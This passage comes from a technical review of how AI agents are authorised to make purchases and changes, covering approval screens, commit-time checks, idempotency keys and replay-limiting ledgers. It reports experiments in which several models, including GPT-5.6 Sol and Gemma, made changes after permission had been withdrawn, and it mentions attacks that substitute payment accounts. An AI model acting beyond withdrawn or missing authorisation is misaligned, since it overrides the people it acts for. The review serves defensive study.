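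Wang and colleagues tested the system with three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, for 492 runs in all. Agents that had only the written policy made at least one change that broke the rules or lacked proper authorisation in 75 runs. This fell to 8 runs with the graph, compared with between 41 and 45 for three existing safeguards. The graph also matched or improved the task completion rate in five of the six combinations of model and task type, so the gain in safety didn't come simply from refusing to act. Separate approval of consequences seems to matter, because unsafe runs in the airline tasks rose from 6 to 18 out of 150 when Wang and colleagues removed only that feature.

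These results are weak evidence about human customers, because a language model played the user, and a simulated customer doesn't get bored or type CONFIRM without paying attention. Each model also attempted each task only once, and two other language models judged whether the actions were safe, with a human settling disagreements. The system relies on developers to write correct rules. If they forget to list a forfeited fare as a consequence, the screen won't show it. The graph also doesn't show whether the agent chose well, so in the shoe experiment the user would see the exact pair and price but not the better pair.

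### How carefully people read approval requests

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested approval screens on 80 people, who made 960 decisions. Half the requests broke the user's original instructions, sometimes in ways that the last step alone didn't reveal. For example, a user allows an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a harmless-looking file that it has built from the full invoices. Each person used one of four screens:

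| What the screen shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

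People who saw more information clearly made better decisions, but they took longer and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower among people who saw that statement than among those who saw the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

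Even with the best screen, people approved about one unsafe request in four. They were volunteers in a 20-minute session in which half the requests were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has seen a hundred harmless requests in a row may pay less attention to the next one.

Incident reports suggest that a valid approval doesn't always show what the user wanted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

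Asking more often can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and argues that a system is safest when it makes fewer requests than it could. Past approvals are also a poor guide to what someone wants. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. If our traveller approved purchases because she was tired, an agent that learned from those approvals could wrongly infer that she wanted them.

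### Setting limits in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that users blocked fewer unrequested actions when they set rules in advance than when they were asked to approve each action. The study had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who set rules in advance blocked 39.6% of the unrequested actions (97 of 245), compared with 59.6% for those asked to approve each action and 53.9% for those helped by an automated reviewer.

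The rules themselves were mostly not to blame, because few of them settled anything. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they often said yes:

| Unrequested purchase | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people whose rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| 12-dollar travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
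| 25-dollar airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

Yan's study doesn't establish why people who set rules were more willing to approve. Assignment wasn't fully random either, because Yan put some later participants only in the group that set rules. But the study does show that "ask me first" gives little protection if the person usually agrees.

This is weaker evidence against limits such as "one ticket, this airline, at most 500 euros", because Yan's rules covered whole categories and had no amounts, sellers or quantities. An AP2 mandate that listed only the flight would reject the 12-dollar insurance as an extra item, just as it rejected the 15-euro seat, even if the traveller didn't notice it.

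Software can also block some harmful actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this with the software behind their consequence statements. In 120 runs with a small language model under attack, blocking reduced the number with harmful effects from 52 to 6. The agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 100 out of 120 instead of 104. Blocking disrupted legitimate work much more when the software could monitor only part of what the agent did.

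Current products often don't offer this combination. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that the only alternative to frequent requests is often an automated reviewer that users have little or no control over.

Fixed limits work for anything software can measure, but consequences the user hasn't considered call for fresh approval. In our traveller's case, software can enforce limits on the price, the airline and the number of tickets without asking her. While the airline holds the seat, it can then send her one request showing the flight, the 480-euro price, the 100-euro change fee and the fact that the fare is non-refundable. She can easily read one request carefully, but a company whose agent books dozens of trips a day can't count on the same attention each time. It would do better to decide once whether the agent may buy non-refundable fares at all.

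## What must the executing component check before it acts?

Just before it acts, the executing component must check that a complete and current permission covers the exact action. The approval the agent read earlier is not enough, because the traveller may since have withdrawn it or the airline may have changed the fare. The check and the purchase also need to be a single step, or something could change between them. If one company holds the permission and another holds the seat, a single-use reservation can connect the two, but a cancellation may then take effect slightly late.

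### The gap between checking and acting

Security engineers call this problem "time of check to time of use". *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic case, in which a program checks a file by name and then opens it by name, but an attacker has swapped the file in between.

With AI agents the gap is wider, because a language model can take several seconds to choose its next action. Jiang and colleagues tried ten open-source browser agents on nine test pages and five real websites, and all ten failed on at least one kind of change between reading the page and clicking. On one test page, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs at most 600 dollars, but the price is 500 dollars when the agent reads the page and 700 when it clicks. Agents that identify a button through the page's code rather than its position on the screen often coped with pop-ups and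 shifting layouts, but that doesn't help when the button is the right one and the price has gone up.

Jiang and colleagues also built a safeguard that monitors the page while the model is processing and cancels the click if anything has changed. It shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second but can't close it, because an agent can't freeze a live web page. An earlier paper, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), combined three countermeasures and reduced such vulnerabilities in agents' runs only from 12% to 8%. The executing component is better placed because it can make the last check where the purchase happens.

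An approval can also fail to cover an action when nothing has changed. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw would still run a script that somebody had rewritten after the user approved it. In the other 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. For example, a Claude Code user could approve a specific version of a plugin and instead get the newest code from a branch with the same name.

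Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and none involves buying a ticket, so they don't show how common the problem is. But they do show that, besides looking for recent changes, the executing component has to compare what it is about to do with what the user approved.

### One justification for one exact action

In July 2026 Santos-Grueiro proposed a condition called commit-time authorisation. At the commit point, the executing component needs five kinds of evidence, all belonging to the same justification:

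| Evidence | What must be true | For the 480-euro flight |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Someone with the right to do so has allowed this exact action and has not withdrawn permission | The traveller's approval still stands |
| Current premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The fare conditions are the ones she saw |
| Finished prerequisites | Everything that had to come first is complete | Her manager has signed off the trip |
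| Binding | The request matches the approved action | The flight, passenger and price are the same |
| Eligible path | The agent's way of reaching the purchase is still open | Nobody has cancelled the task or given it to another agent |

In symbols, let c be the exact action, and let J be a justification made up of a grant g, premises P, prerequisites O, a binding b and a path e. Then

Valid(J) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

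where ∧ means "and". The last five terms are the five rows of the table. The first three concern the evidence itself: every required item is present exactly once, each comes from a party entitled to vouch for it, and all the items name the same justification. The executing component may act if

∃ J ∈ 𝒞 such that Valid(J)

which means that at least one justification in the set 𝒞 presented to it is valid. A policy can leave out premises, prerequisites or the path where they don't matter, but it must always require a grant and a binding.

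The executing component needs only one valid justification to act. If the traveller and her assistant have each approved the flight and the assistant withdraws approval, the traveller's approval still covers it. A component that checked only the assistant's approval would refuse a purchase the traveller wants.

The binding must connect the action to what the user originally approved. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, give the example of a payment to a merchant listed under a short name. Software converts the name into an account number, and an attacker who controls that software substitutes another account. If the system issues a permit only after the conversion, the permit will match the attacker's payment. Zheng and Yang therefore require a trusted directory to sign the link between the name and the account.

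If the policy's premises omit a relevant fact, the component may make a purchase it should have refused. Including irrelevant facts can block harmless purchases. Santos-Grueiro tested nine cases in which something unrelated to the action had changed. The services allowed the action in all nine when they checked only the facts relevant to it, and in none when they used a counter that went up after any change. An airline with such a counter might refuse our traveller because another passenger had just chosen a meal.

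### Why parts of two approvals don't make a whole one

Suppose the traveller approves the 480-euro flight while the fare is refundable. The airline then makes it non-refundable at the same price. She approves the new version, thinks again and withdraws that second approval. Nobody has withdrawn the first one, so the records look like this:

| Approval | Permission | Fare conditions when she approved |
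|---|---|---|
| First | Live | Refundable, now out of date |
| Second | Withdrawn | Non-refundable, still current |

A component that checks each item separately will find that the first approval still permits it to buy this flight for 480 euros, and that the record from the second approval matches the current fare conditions. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and up to date, so the component buys a non-refundable ticket, which the traveller had decided against.

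Commit-time authorisation requires one approval that satisfies every item (∃ J ∀ item). The faulty check reverses the order of the quantifiers, so it requires only that each item has some approval that satisfies it (∀ item ∃ J). The first approval fails because its fare conditions are out of date, and the second fails because the traveller has withdrawn it. The component can detect a mixture of the two because every piece of evidence is labelled with the approval it belongs to.

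Santos-Grueiro observed this failure only in cases built to produce it, so there is no evidence yet that it has affected a real product. A simpler defence is to include the fare version in the permission. AP2 does something similar by including a hash of the final order in the mandate when the traveller approves that order. This helps only if the airline includes the fare conditions in the order.

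### When one service owns both records

If the airline records the permission and the seat in the same database, it can check the permission and sell the seat in a single transaction, during which nobody else can change the relevant records. A withdrawal of permission that arrives before the transaction stops the purchase, but after the transaction the traveller has to ask for a refund.

Budgets need the same protection, because two purchases that are each within the limit can together exceed it. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent nine of its ten credits. Two agents check the budget at the same moment, each finds one credit left, and both spend it. Similarly, if our traveller's 500 euros had to cover all her bookings, two agents could each buy a 480-euro flight.

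Peng and Wu tested 256 competing transfers against a budget with room for 50. Systems that checked the budget first and paid afterwards let through about 80 on average. Systems that kept the budget protected between the check and the payment let through exactly 50.

A human approver makes the gap much longer. If the system checks the budget again after the manager approves, it won't overspend, but it may have to reject the purchase because another one has used the money. When Peng and Wu ran competing transfers during a one-second approval period, every pending approval failed for this reason. Reserving the money during that period prevented all of these failures but slowed other work. In the largest test, 12% of unrelated transfers finished during the approval period, compared with 18% when the system checked again at the end.

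These were scripted tests on one database. Peng and Wu note that many outside services can't take part in a database transaction, and they leave designing a protocol for those services to later work.

### When two services own them

An airline can't lock a record in the traveller's wallet while it issues a ticket. Santos-Grueiro instead has the authorising service pass a limited piece of its authority to the executing one. This is a single-use reservation, which reserves permission and has nothing to do with holding a seat:

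1. The authorising service checks the traveller's approval for this exact purchase.
2. It signs a reservation that names the approval, the purchase and the version of the fare. The reservation also has an expiry time and a number that the service never uses again.
3. The airline checks the signature and the expiry time, and compares the purchase and the fare version with its own records.
4. In one transaction, the airline marks the number as used and issues the ticket. It will refuse any later request with the same number.

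The airline can complete the last two steps without contacting the authorising service again, so it won't know if the approval is withdrawn in the meantime. In one test, the authorising service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock and set it to expire at tick 12. The approval ended at tick 11, but the executing service would still accept the reservation up to and including tick 12, and refused it at tick 13.

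If a reservation lasts for τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, the airline can use it no later than

τ + 2ε

after issue. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 1.002 seconds. A traveller who cancels half a second after the authorising service issues the reservation may therefore still get the ticket. The delay is small compared with the 55 minutes for which her AP2 mandate would have looked valid after she pressed "cancel" at 10:05.

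A shorter reservation reduces this delay but may expire before the airline can use it. Santos-Grueiro ran 16 purchasing processes at once, each changing a different record, with the two services on separate cloud machines. About 97% of the changes succeeded with 100-millisecond reservations, and all of them succeeded with 300-millisecond reservations. When all 16 processes tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, however long the reservation lasted, because the first change made the version in the other 15 out of date. That is the right outcome for the last seat on a flight, but if one version number covered the whole flight, the airline would also turn away 15 passengers who wanted other seats.

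Other designs can react to a withdrawal immediately. Zheng and Yang's system checks for revocation again at the last step. When Santos-Grueiro ran their published code, it refused a permit whose underlying approval had ended, but accepted one issued for version 7 of a record that had since moved to version 8. An airline using that code would detect that the traveller had withdrawn her approval, but would need an additional check to detect that the fare had changed.

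Using an outside payment processor also changes the deadline for withdrawing authorisation. In *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026), if the payment system can join the transaction, authorisation can be withdrawn until the money moves. Otherwise, the software first records the payment as submitted, and withdrawing authorisation after that stops later payments but not this one.

The processor may still be able to cancel the payment. Tong and colleagues sent "confirm" and "cancel" requests at the same time for 30 payments in Stripe's test mode. The cancellation took effect every time, and Stripe charged nothing. This is reassuring, but 30 trials under one timing pattern don't show that a cancellation will always take effect. If the processor's reply gets lost, the system also has to decide whether it can safely try again.

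### What agents do when permission changes

The executing component's check would matter less if agents reliably noticed changes themselves. Santos-Grueiro tested whether five models do so: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The first test used three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The agent had to change an address, return an item and cancel an order. Santos-Grueiro added a rule that the agent needed permission to alter the account, then withdrew the permission just before its first change. With no check at that point, four models each completed all three tasks and Qwen completed one. The benchmark's official scorer gave full marks for all 13 unauthorised results, because it checks only the final state of the database.

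The agents could not have known about the late withdrawal, so these results don't reflect on their judgement. The original benchmark has no such permission rule, so the scorer isn't exactly faulty either. But a company that chose an agent on its task score alone would not learn whether the agent had permission for what it did.

A larger experiment did test the agents' judgement. In each of its 18 tasks, an agent read records, prepared a change and then made it. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent had started, the test withdrew the approval or altered something the approval depended on. There were three experimental conditions: the agent received no signal, received a notice along with the result of its preparation, or had a tool for looking up the current status. Each task had two such interventions, so each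 model had 36 runs in each experimental condition.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The figures show how often the agent finished the task by making an unauthorised change. Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity requests blocked some runs.

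The first column makes the agents look more careless than they were. In 22 of the 36 runs, their ordinary tools could not have revealed the change, so finishing the task was bound to be unauthorised. In the other 14, rereading the records would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorised change in eight of those runs and Gemma in 13.

Notices worked well when they arrived in time. But in 12 of its 15 failures with a notice, Qwen had sent the final change together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it. The status tool helped only the agents that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. Telling agents about fare changes will therefore prevent many mistakes, but the airline still has to check at the commit point, because a fare can change after the agent reads the last notice.

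### What the protected services prevented

When the services in that experiment checked permission at the moment of the change, no unauthorised change went through. This was guaranteed, because the services and the scoring used the same rule. In 42 of the 108 protected runs per model, the agent could fix the problem after a refusal, for example by refreshing an outdated fact. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 of these runs and Qwen in nine.

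Santos-Grueiro also compared ways of protecting a record when a separate service holds the approval. The five models prepared the same kind of change 300 times in all, and every combination of case and protection gave the same result in each of its 15 runs:

| Case | No check | Checks only the record's version | Checks both services, then writes | Single-use reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
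| Approval ends before the check | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Approval ends just after the check | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly allowed | Refused |
| A second approval is still valid | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The third row shows why the check and the purchase should be inseparable. Checking both services shortly before the purchase still misses a withdrawal that comes just after the check. These results mostly follow from the designs, so the 300 runs show that the software behaves as intended and are not 300 independent pieces of evidence. In every run with a withdrawal, the withdrawal came before the authorising service issued the reservation. Only the test with the simulated clock covers a withdrawal after that point.

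The gap also exists in LangChain, an ordinary toolkit for building agents. LangChain can pause an agent until a human approves its next action, but it then carries out the action without checking whether anything changed during the pause. In 23 runs where something had changed, LangChain made 28 unauthorised changes. An added check refused all 28 in matching runs. Even a very careful model could not have stepped in, because it had no turn between the approval and the action.

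CommitGate, the software that selects a valid justification, added little delay. On average, it took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler authoriser, while the complete process took 47 to 57 milliseconds. The simpler authoriser also used single-use reservations, so these figures measure only the time added by CommitGate's more detailed evidence, not the total time taken by checking at the commit point.

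Santos-Grueiro proved the main guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Every action that goes through the check has a complete, valid justification at the moment it takes effect, and nobody can use a reservation twice or for a different action. The proofs assume that:

- no purchase can bypass the check
- the check and the purchase are indivisible
- the policy lists every fact that matters
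- the services that vouch for those facts are honest and never reuse an identifier

Another theorem shows that a live approval was given for the current version of the record, which rules out mixing two approvals. The theorem doesn't cover Santos-Grueiro's two-service prototypes, because they don't satisfy all of its conditions. The proofs are also about a mathematical model rather than the Python code, and they don't cover recovery after a crash.

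Independent tests show that the executing component's ability to stop invalid actions depends heavily on which facts it checks. In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) simulated 4,403 actions that became invalid after approval. A check at approval time let all of them through. At the commit point, checking only the action let through 61%, checking only the permission and related state let through 39%, and checking everything stopped them all. Shu then tried a broader set of attacks written by Zheng and Yang. Shu's own design let through 25% of the harmful actions, Shu's reconstruction of Santos-Grueiro's design let through 44.5%, and Zheng and Yang's system let through none.

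Santos-Grueiro replies that the reconstruction used a different policy and executing component, and that some attacks concern where data came from, which commit-time authorisation doesn't cover unless the policy requires it. Zheng and Yang's system also had an advantage because they designed the tests. The ranking is therefore not very informative, but Shu's design failed on the kinds of fact it had not been built to check, and an airline's design would fail in the same way.

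### A broker for agents that operate screens

An agent that operates a computer can often make the same purchase in several ways, such as by clicking on the airline's website, typing a command or calling a programming interface. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, describe a broker for such agents, published in October 2026. It works in two stages, prepare and commit:

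1. The agent proposes an action and the route it will use. The broker translates the action into a standard description, checks it against the user's permission and reads the current state of the records.
2. If all is well, the broker issues a single-use pass for that action on that route.
3. When the agent is ready to commit, the broker translates the request again. It compares the agent, route, action, permission, records and history of earlier actions with those in the pass, and checks that the permission has not expired.
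4. If everything matches, the system uses up the pass and makes the purchase in one step, and the executing component returns a receipt.

The pass records the route because two routes to the same purchase can have different default settings. For example, the airline's website might leave travel insurance unticked while its programming interface adds it automatically. If the agent prepares the purchase on the website and then tries to use the pass on the programming interface, the broker cancels the pass and the agent has to prepare the purchase again.

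The history matters because two actions that are each permitted can be forbidden in combination. For example, an agent may have permission to read a confidential document and to send messages outside the company, but not to send the document outside. The broker would refuse the message even if the agent had read the document through a different interface.

The broker reports "commit" only if it has a matching receipt, and "deny" if a check failed before the purchase. If the purchase may have happened but no valid receipt arrived, the result is "indeterminate". The agent must not treat that as a refusal and buy the flight again.

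Commit-time authorisation can accept any one of several complete justifications, whereas the broker accepts only the pass it issued. The broker also needs up-to-date permission and records at the moment of purchase, and Zhu and Wang assume it can get them. Santos-Grueiro's reservation addresses the difficulty of getting them when the airline and the authorising service are separate companies, but it makes cancellation slightly late.

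Zhu and Wang tested 12 kinds of action on each of five interfaces, for a total of 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios through two versions of the software, and all 3,464 runs ended as expected. Another 168 tests, in which they changed a record, swapped the route, reused a pass or withheld a receipt around the commit point, also ended as expected. They also modelled a simpler broker that ignored the route, record state and history, and it got 292 of the 1,732 scenarios wrong.

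All the scenarios were synthetic, with no language model or real website, and Zhu and Wang have not released the software. The tests show that the program follows its own rules, but they can't show that a company has listed every route to its ticketing system, which the guarantee requires. If an airline forgot to list an old interface for travel agencies, an agent could use it to buy the 620-euro flight without going through the broker.

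## How is a purchase made to happen once and only once?

A purchase happens once and only once if every attempt at it carries the same identifier and the executing component acts on that identifier only once. The authorising component must also remember which approvals it has used, or an agent can get fresh permission for a purchase it has already made. These measures don't repair a purchase that stops halfway, with the money taken and no ticket issued, so the companies involved then have to compare their records and finish the purchase or reverse it.

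### What an agent can learn from silence

Suppose the agent orders the 480-euro flight at 10:20. The airline charges the card and issues the ticket, but its reply gets lost, so the agent orders the flight again at 10:21. The traveller now has two tickets and has paid 960 euros, although each purchase was within her 500-euro limit.

When no reply comes, the agent can't tell whether its request never arrived, succeeded or is still on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how nine recent models handle such failures in a simulation of six online services, including billing and email. The table shows how often eight of them caused a duplicate action and leaves out the ninth, whose runs were incomplete.

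| What goes wrong | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeds but the reply gets lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action succeeds but the service reports an error | 8% | 47% |
| The request is delayed and succeeds after the agent stops waiting | 56% | About 70% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models coped well with lost replies because they usually checked whether the action had happened before trying again. This check doesn't help with a delayed request, since it finds nothing and the agent concludes it should repeat the order.

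Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Imagine that the agent's request has vanished, or that it is stuck in a queue and will arrive later. In both cases the agent sees a timeout and then finds no booking. An agent that always completes its task must order again if the request has vanished, so it will also order again if the request is merely stuck. If the agent always finishes within time T, and new bookings take up to λ to appear in the airline's records, it will buy two tickets whenever the delay δ satisfies

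δ > T + λ

Waiting works if the airline guarantees a maximum delay. When every delayed request in Li's tests took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of tasks right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait got only 84% right, and the average task took about 50 minutes, in which time the last seat on a flight could easily sell.

Ordinary networking software often repeats failed requests automatically, so a purchase can be duplicated before the model sees an error. Even a careful model can't prevent this. When Li added automatic retries, the share of tasks with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

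### Idempotency keys

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request. If the airline receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of selling another ticket, so the agent can safely repeat its request until it gets a reply.

The billing service in Li's simulation follows Stripe's rules for idempotency keys. It returns the original charge when a key is repeated with the same details, and an error when the details differ. A retry with the same key therefore can't turn a 480-euro charge into a 530-euro one.

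At first, only billing and one social network in the simulation accepted keys. When Li extended them to every service that needed them, duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for delayed requests and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. Agents used the keys in 98% of the runs with a fault, without extra software to add them.

Most of the remaining problems came from agents that used keys inconsistently. Agents retried delayed requests with the original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those retries caused a duplicate. Twice the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates.

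Ordinary software should therefore create and store the key, so that the model can't change it. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute a key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the current time period. If the software recomputes that key in the next time period, or another agent takes over the task, the key changes and no longer prevents a duplicate. If the traveller deliberately buys two identical 20-euro vouchers within one period, the shop may treat them as one purchase. It would be better to derive the key from the traveller's approval, which stays the same however many times the agent tries.

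### Fresh tokens for a used approval

A single-use token can fail to prevent duplicate payments, as *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows. A user confirms one transfer of 500 dollars, and the authorising component issues a token, z₁. The transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost, so the agent requests permission again. The authorising component has a record that z₁ was used, but no record that the new request comes from the same confirmation. It therefore issues another token, z₂, and the agent transfers another 500 dollars.

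The agent used each token only once but used the user's approval twice. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay. The single-use reservations described in the previous section would have the same weakness if the authorising service could issue a second reservation for an approval that had already produced a ticket.

### How CapLease identifies an approval

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, starts work after another component has decided that the agent may take an action. Its job is to limit how many times that decision can take effect. It identifies an approval without reference to any token:

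α = (σ, e, b)

Here σ is the action, including the user, the operation, all its details and its target. The confirmation event e is the particular occasion when the user approved the action, and b is the number of times the action is allowed to happen. For our traveller, σ is buying one ticket on EA214 from Example Air for 480 euros, e is the fingerprint check with which she approved it, and b is 1.

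CapLease stores these in a durable ledger, so the record survives a crash. The record also contains a validity period, a permanent record number and the context in which an agent may use the approval, such as the session. The ledger allows only one record for each combination of σ and e. If the agent asks again, even from a new session, it gets the existing record instead of another permission.

Each record has b slots, one for each permitted purchase. A slot moves through three states:

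| State | What it means | What to do after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | The approval is available, and nobody has started the purchase | Start the purchase, unless the user has withdrawn permission |
| Prepared | One attempt has claimed the slot, and the purchase may have happened | Repeat the request with the same key |
| Committed | The seller has returned a receipt with the matching key | Nothing, because the purchase is complete |

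If several agents try to claim a slot at once, the ledger lets only one of them move it from "issued" to "prepared". It then computes the idempotency key:

k = H(ν ∥ j ∥ tool)

H is a hash function, ν is the record number, j is the slot number, "tool" is the system that carries out the action, and ∥ joins the values together. None of these values changes when the agent restarts or retries, so the key doesn't change either.

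The traveller can withdraw permission while the slot is "issued". Once it is "prepared", the request may already have reached the airline, and CapLease continues with the existing key. If an agent passes the task to another, the ledger sets aside part of the original budget for the second agent, so the two can't each spend the full amount.

### Why one approval produces at most one ticket

For a given approval, let N_issue be the number of slots that the ledger has made available, N_admit the number that attempts have claimed, and N_effect the number of purchases that really happened. Three facts limit these numbers:

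- The ledger keeps one record per approval and creates at most b slots in it, so N_issue ≤ b.
- An attempt can claim only an issued slot, and a claimed slot never becomes available again, so N_admit ≤ N_issue.
- Every retry for a claimed slot carries the same key, and the airline acts on each key at most once, so N_effect ≤ N_admit.

Together they give

N_effect ≤ N_admit ≤ N_issue ≤ b

With b = 1, the traveller can get at most one ticket from one approval.

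The last of the three facts depends on the airline. Suppose its system ignores the key and the agent's software sends the same request three times. The ledger has still issued one slot and admitted one purchase, but the airline may sell three tickets. If it does, N_effect is 3 while N_admit is 1, so the inequality between them fails, though the rest of the chain still holds. CapLease can prevent excess permissions by itself, but it can prevent excess purchases only if the executing component uses the key.

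The chain also allows zero purchases. To get exactly one, the software has to keep retrying with the same key until it receives an answer. Li proves that this works even when requests are delayed and duplicated, if the service acts on each key only once and remembers the outcome. An airline that deleted the key too early would treat a late retry as a new order.

### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and sending messages. They combined each action with four kinds of uncertain outcome and ran every combination three times per model family, for 10,152 runs. The agents made 4,036 equivalent repeat requests, a rate of 39.8%:

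| What happened after the original request | Rate of equivalent repeat requests |
|---|---|
| The reply was lost | 58% |
| The request timed out | 46% |
| The reply was ambiguous | 31% |
| Another agent took over, or the agent restarted | 24% |

The 58% for lost replies and Li's 0.5% aren't directly comparable, because Xu and colleagues counted requests, whereas Li counted actions that actually happened twice. Li's agents could also usually look up what had happened, and their instructions told them to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates in the cases that a lookup could resolve rose from 12% to 22% across six models. Neither experiment measured the rate for real ticket purchases, but both give a good reason not to rely on the agent's memory.

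Xu and colleagues also compared CapLease with other controls in 282 simulated workflows. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard are existing systems that check whether an agent may take an action, while SUDP issues a single-use grant for one exact operation. The figures show how often each kind of failure got past each control.

| Control | Unauthorised original action | Altered details | Fresh permission for a used approval | Same permission used twice |
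|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Usage limits only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority check and CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SUDP enforces single use, but it still allowed a fresh grant every time. These results aren't a fair ranking of the published systems, because most of them were not designed to count how often an agent uses an approval.

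Crashes didn't break the limits either. Xu and colleagues ran 12,000 schedules in which they killed and restarted the software at one of twelve points. No used approval became available again and no extra attempt got through. No action happened twice when the receiving service honoured the key, but when it ignored the key, a crash after the action and before the receipt produced duplicates, as the inequality predicts.

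### An ordinary server ledger does just as well

The server ledger in the last row of the table uses the same records and three states as CapLease. The difference is that CapLease gives the executing component a signed copy of the approval's terms, while the server ledger gives it only a reference and responds to its queries. The two did equally well in every replay and recovery test, including 28,200 races between withdrawing an approval and using it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from the durable record, not the signed copy.

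An airline that runs both components may therefore need only a well-designed table in a database it already has. A signed copy is more useful when separate companies need to read the terms for themselves. Speed is unlikely to matter in either case, because CapLease's steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

Both designs have to recognise when two requests mean the same thing. "Frankfurt" and "FRA" may describe the same airport, but simple text comparison treats them as different. In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent requests, rules written for each tool reduced the share of pairs missed from 13.9% to 0.9%. The rules didn't wrongly merge any of another 324 pairs whose requests had different effects.

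These safeguards also depend on the confirmation event staying the same. If the agent gets no response to its purchase request and asks the traveller "Shall I buy this flight?" a second time, her answer may count as a new confirmation, and the ledger will correctly allow another purchase. The confirmation screen should therefore warn her that an earlier attempt is unresolved.

CapLease ties each confirmation to an exact action. That suits a traveller who approves EA214 at 480 euros, but not one who lets her agent choose between EA214 and EA218. If the reply about EA214 is lost, the agent might buy EA218, which is a different action under the same permission. To prevent a second purchase, the ledger would have to count purchases against the whole permission, and AP2's rules matter here.

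### AP2 puts the duty on the shopping agent

Under AP2, the shopping agent must not present an open mandate again until it receives a receipt rejecting its previous attempt. If the reply about EA214 gets lost, the agent has no rejection and must not buy EA218. A compliant agent will therefore never buy both flights, but it may buy neither if the original request never arrived.

AP2's documents leave most of the enforcement to the agent itself:

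| Party | Duty concerning repeated use of a one-time mandate |
|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Must not present the mandate again without a rejection, and narrows what the mandate allows after a success |
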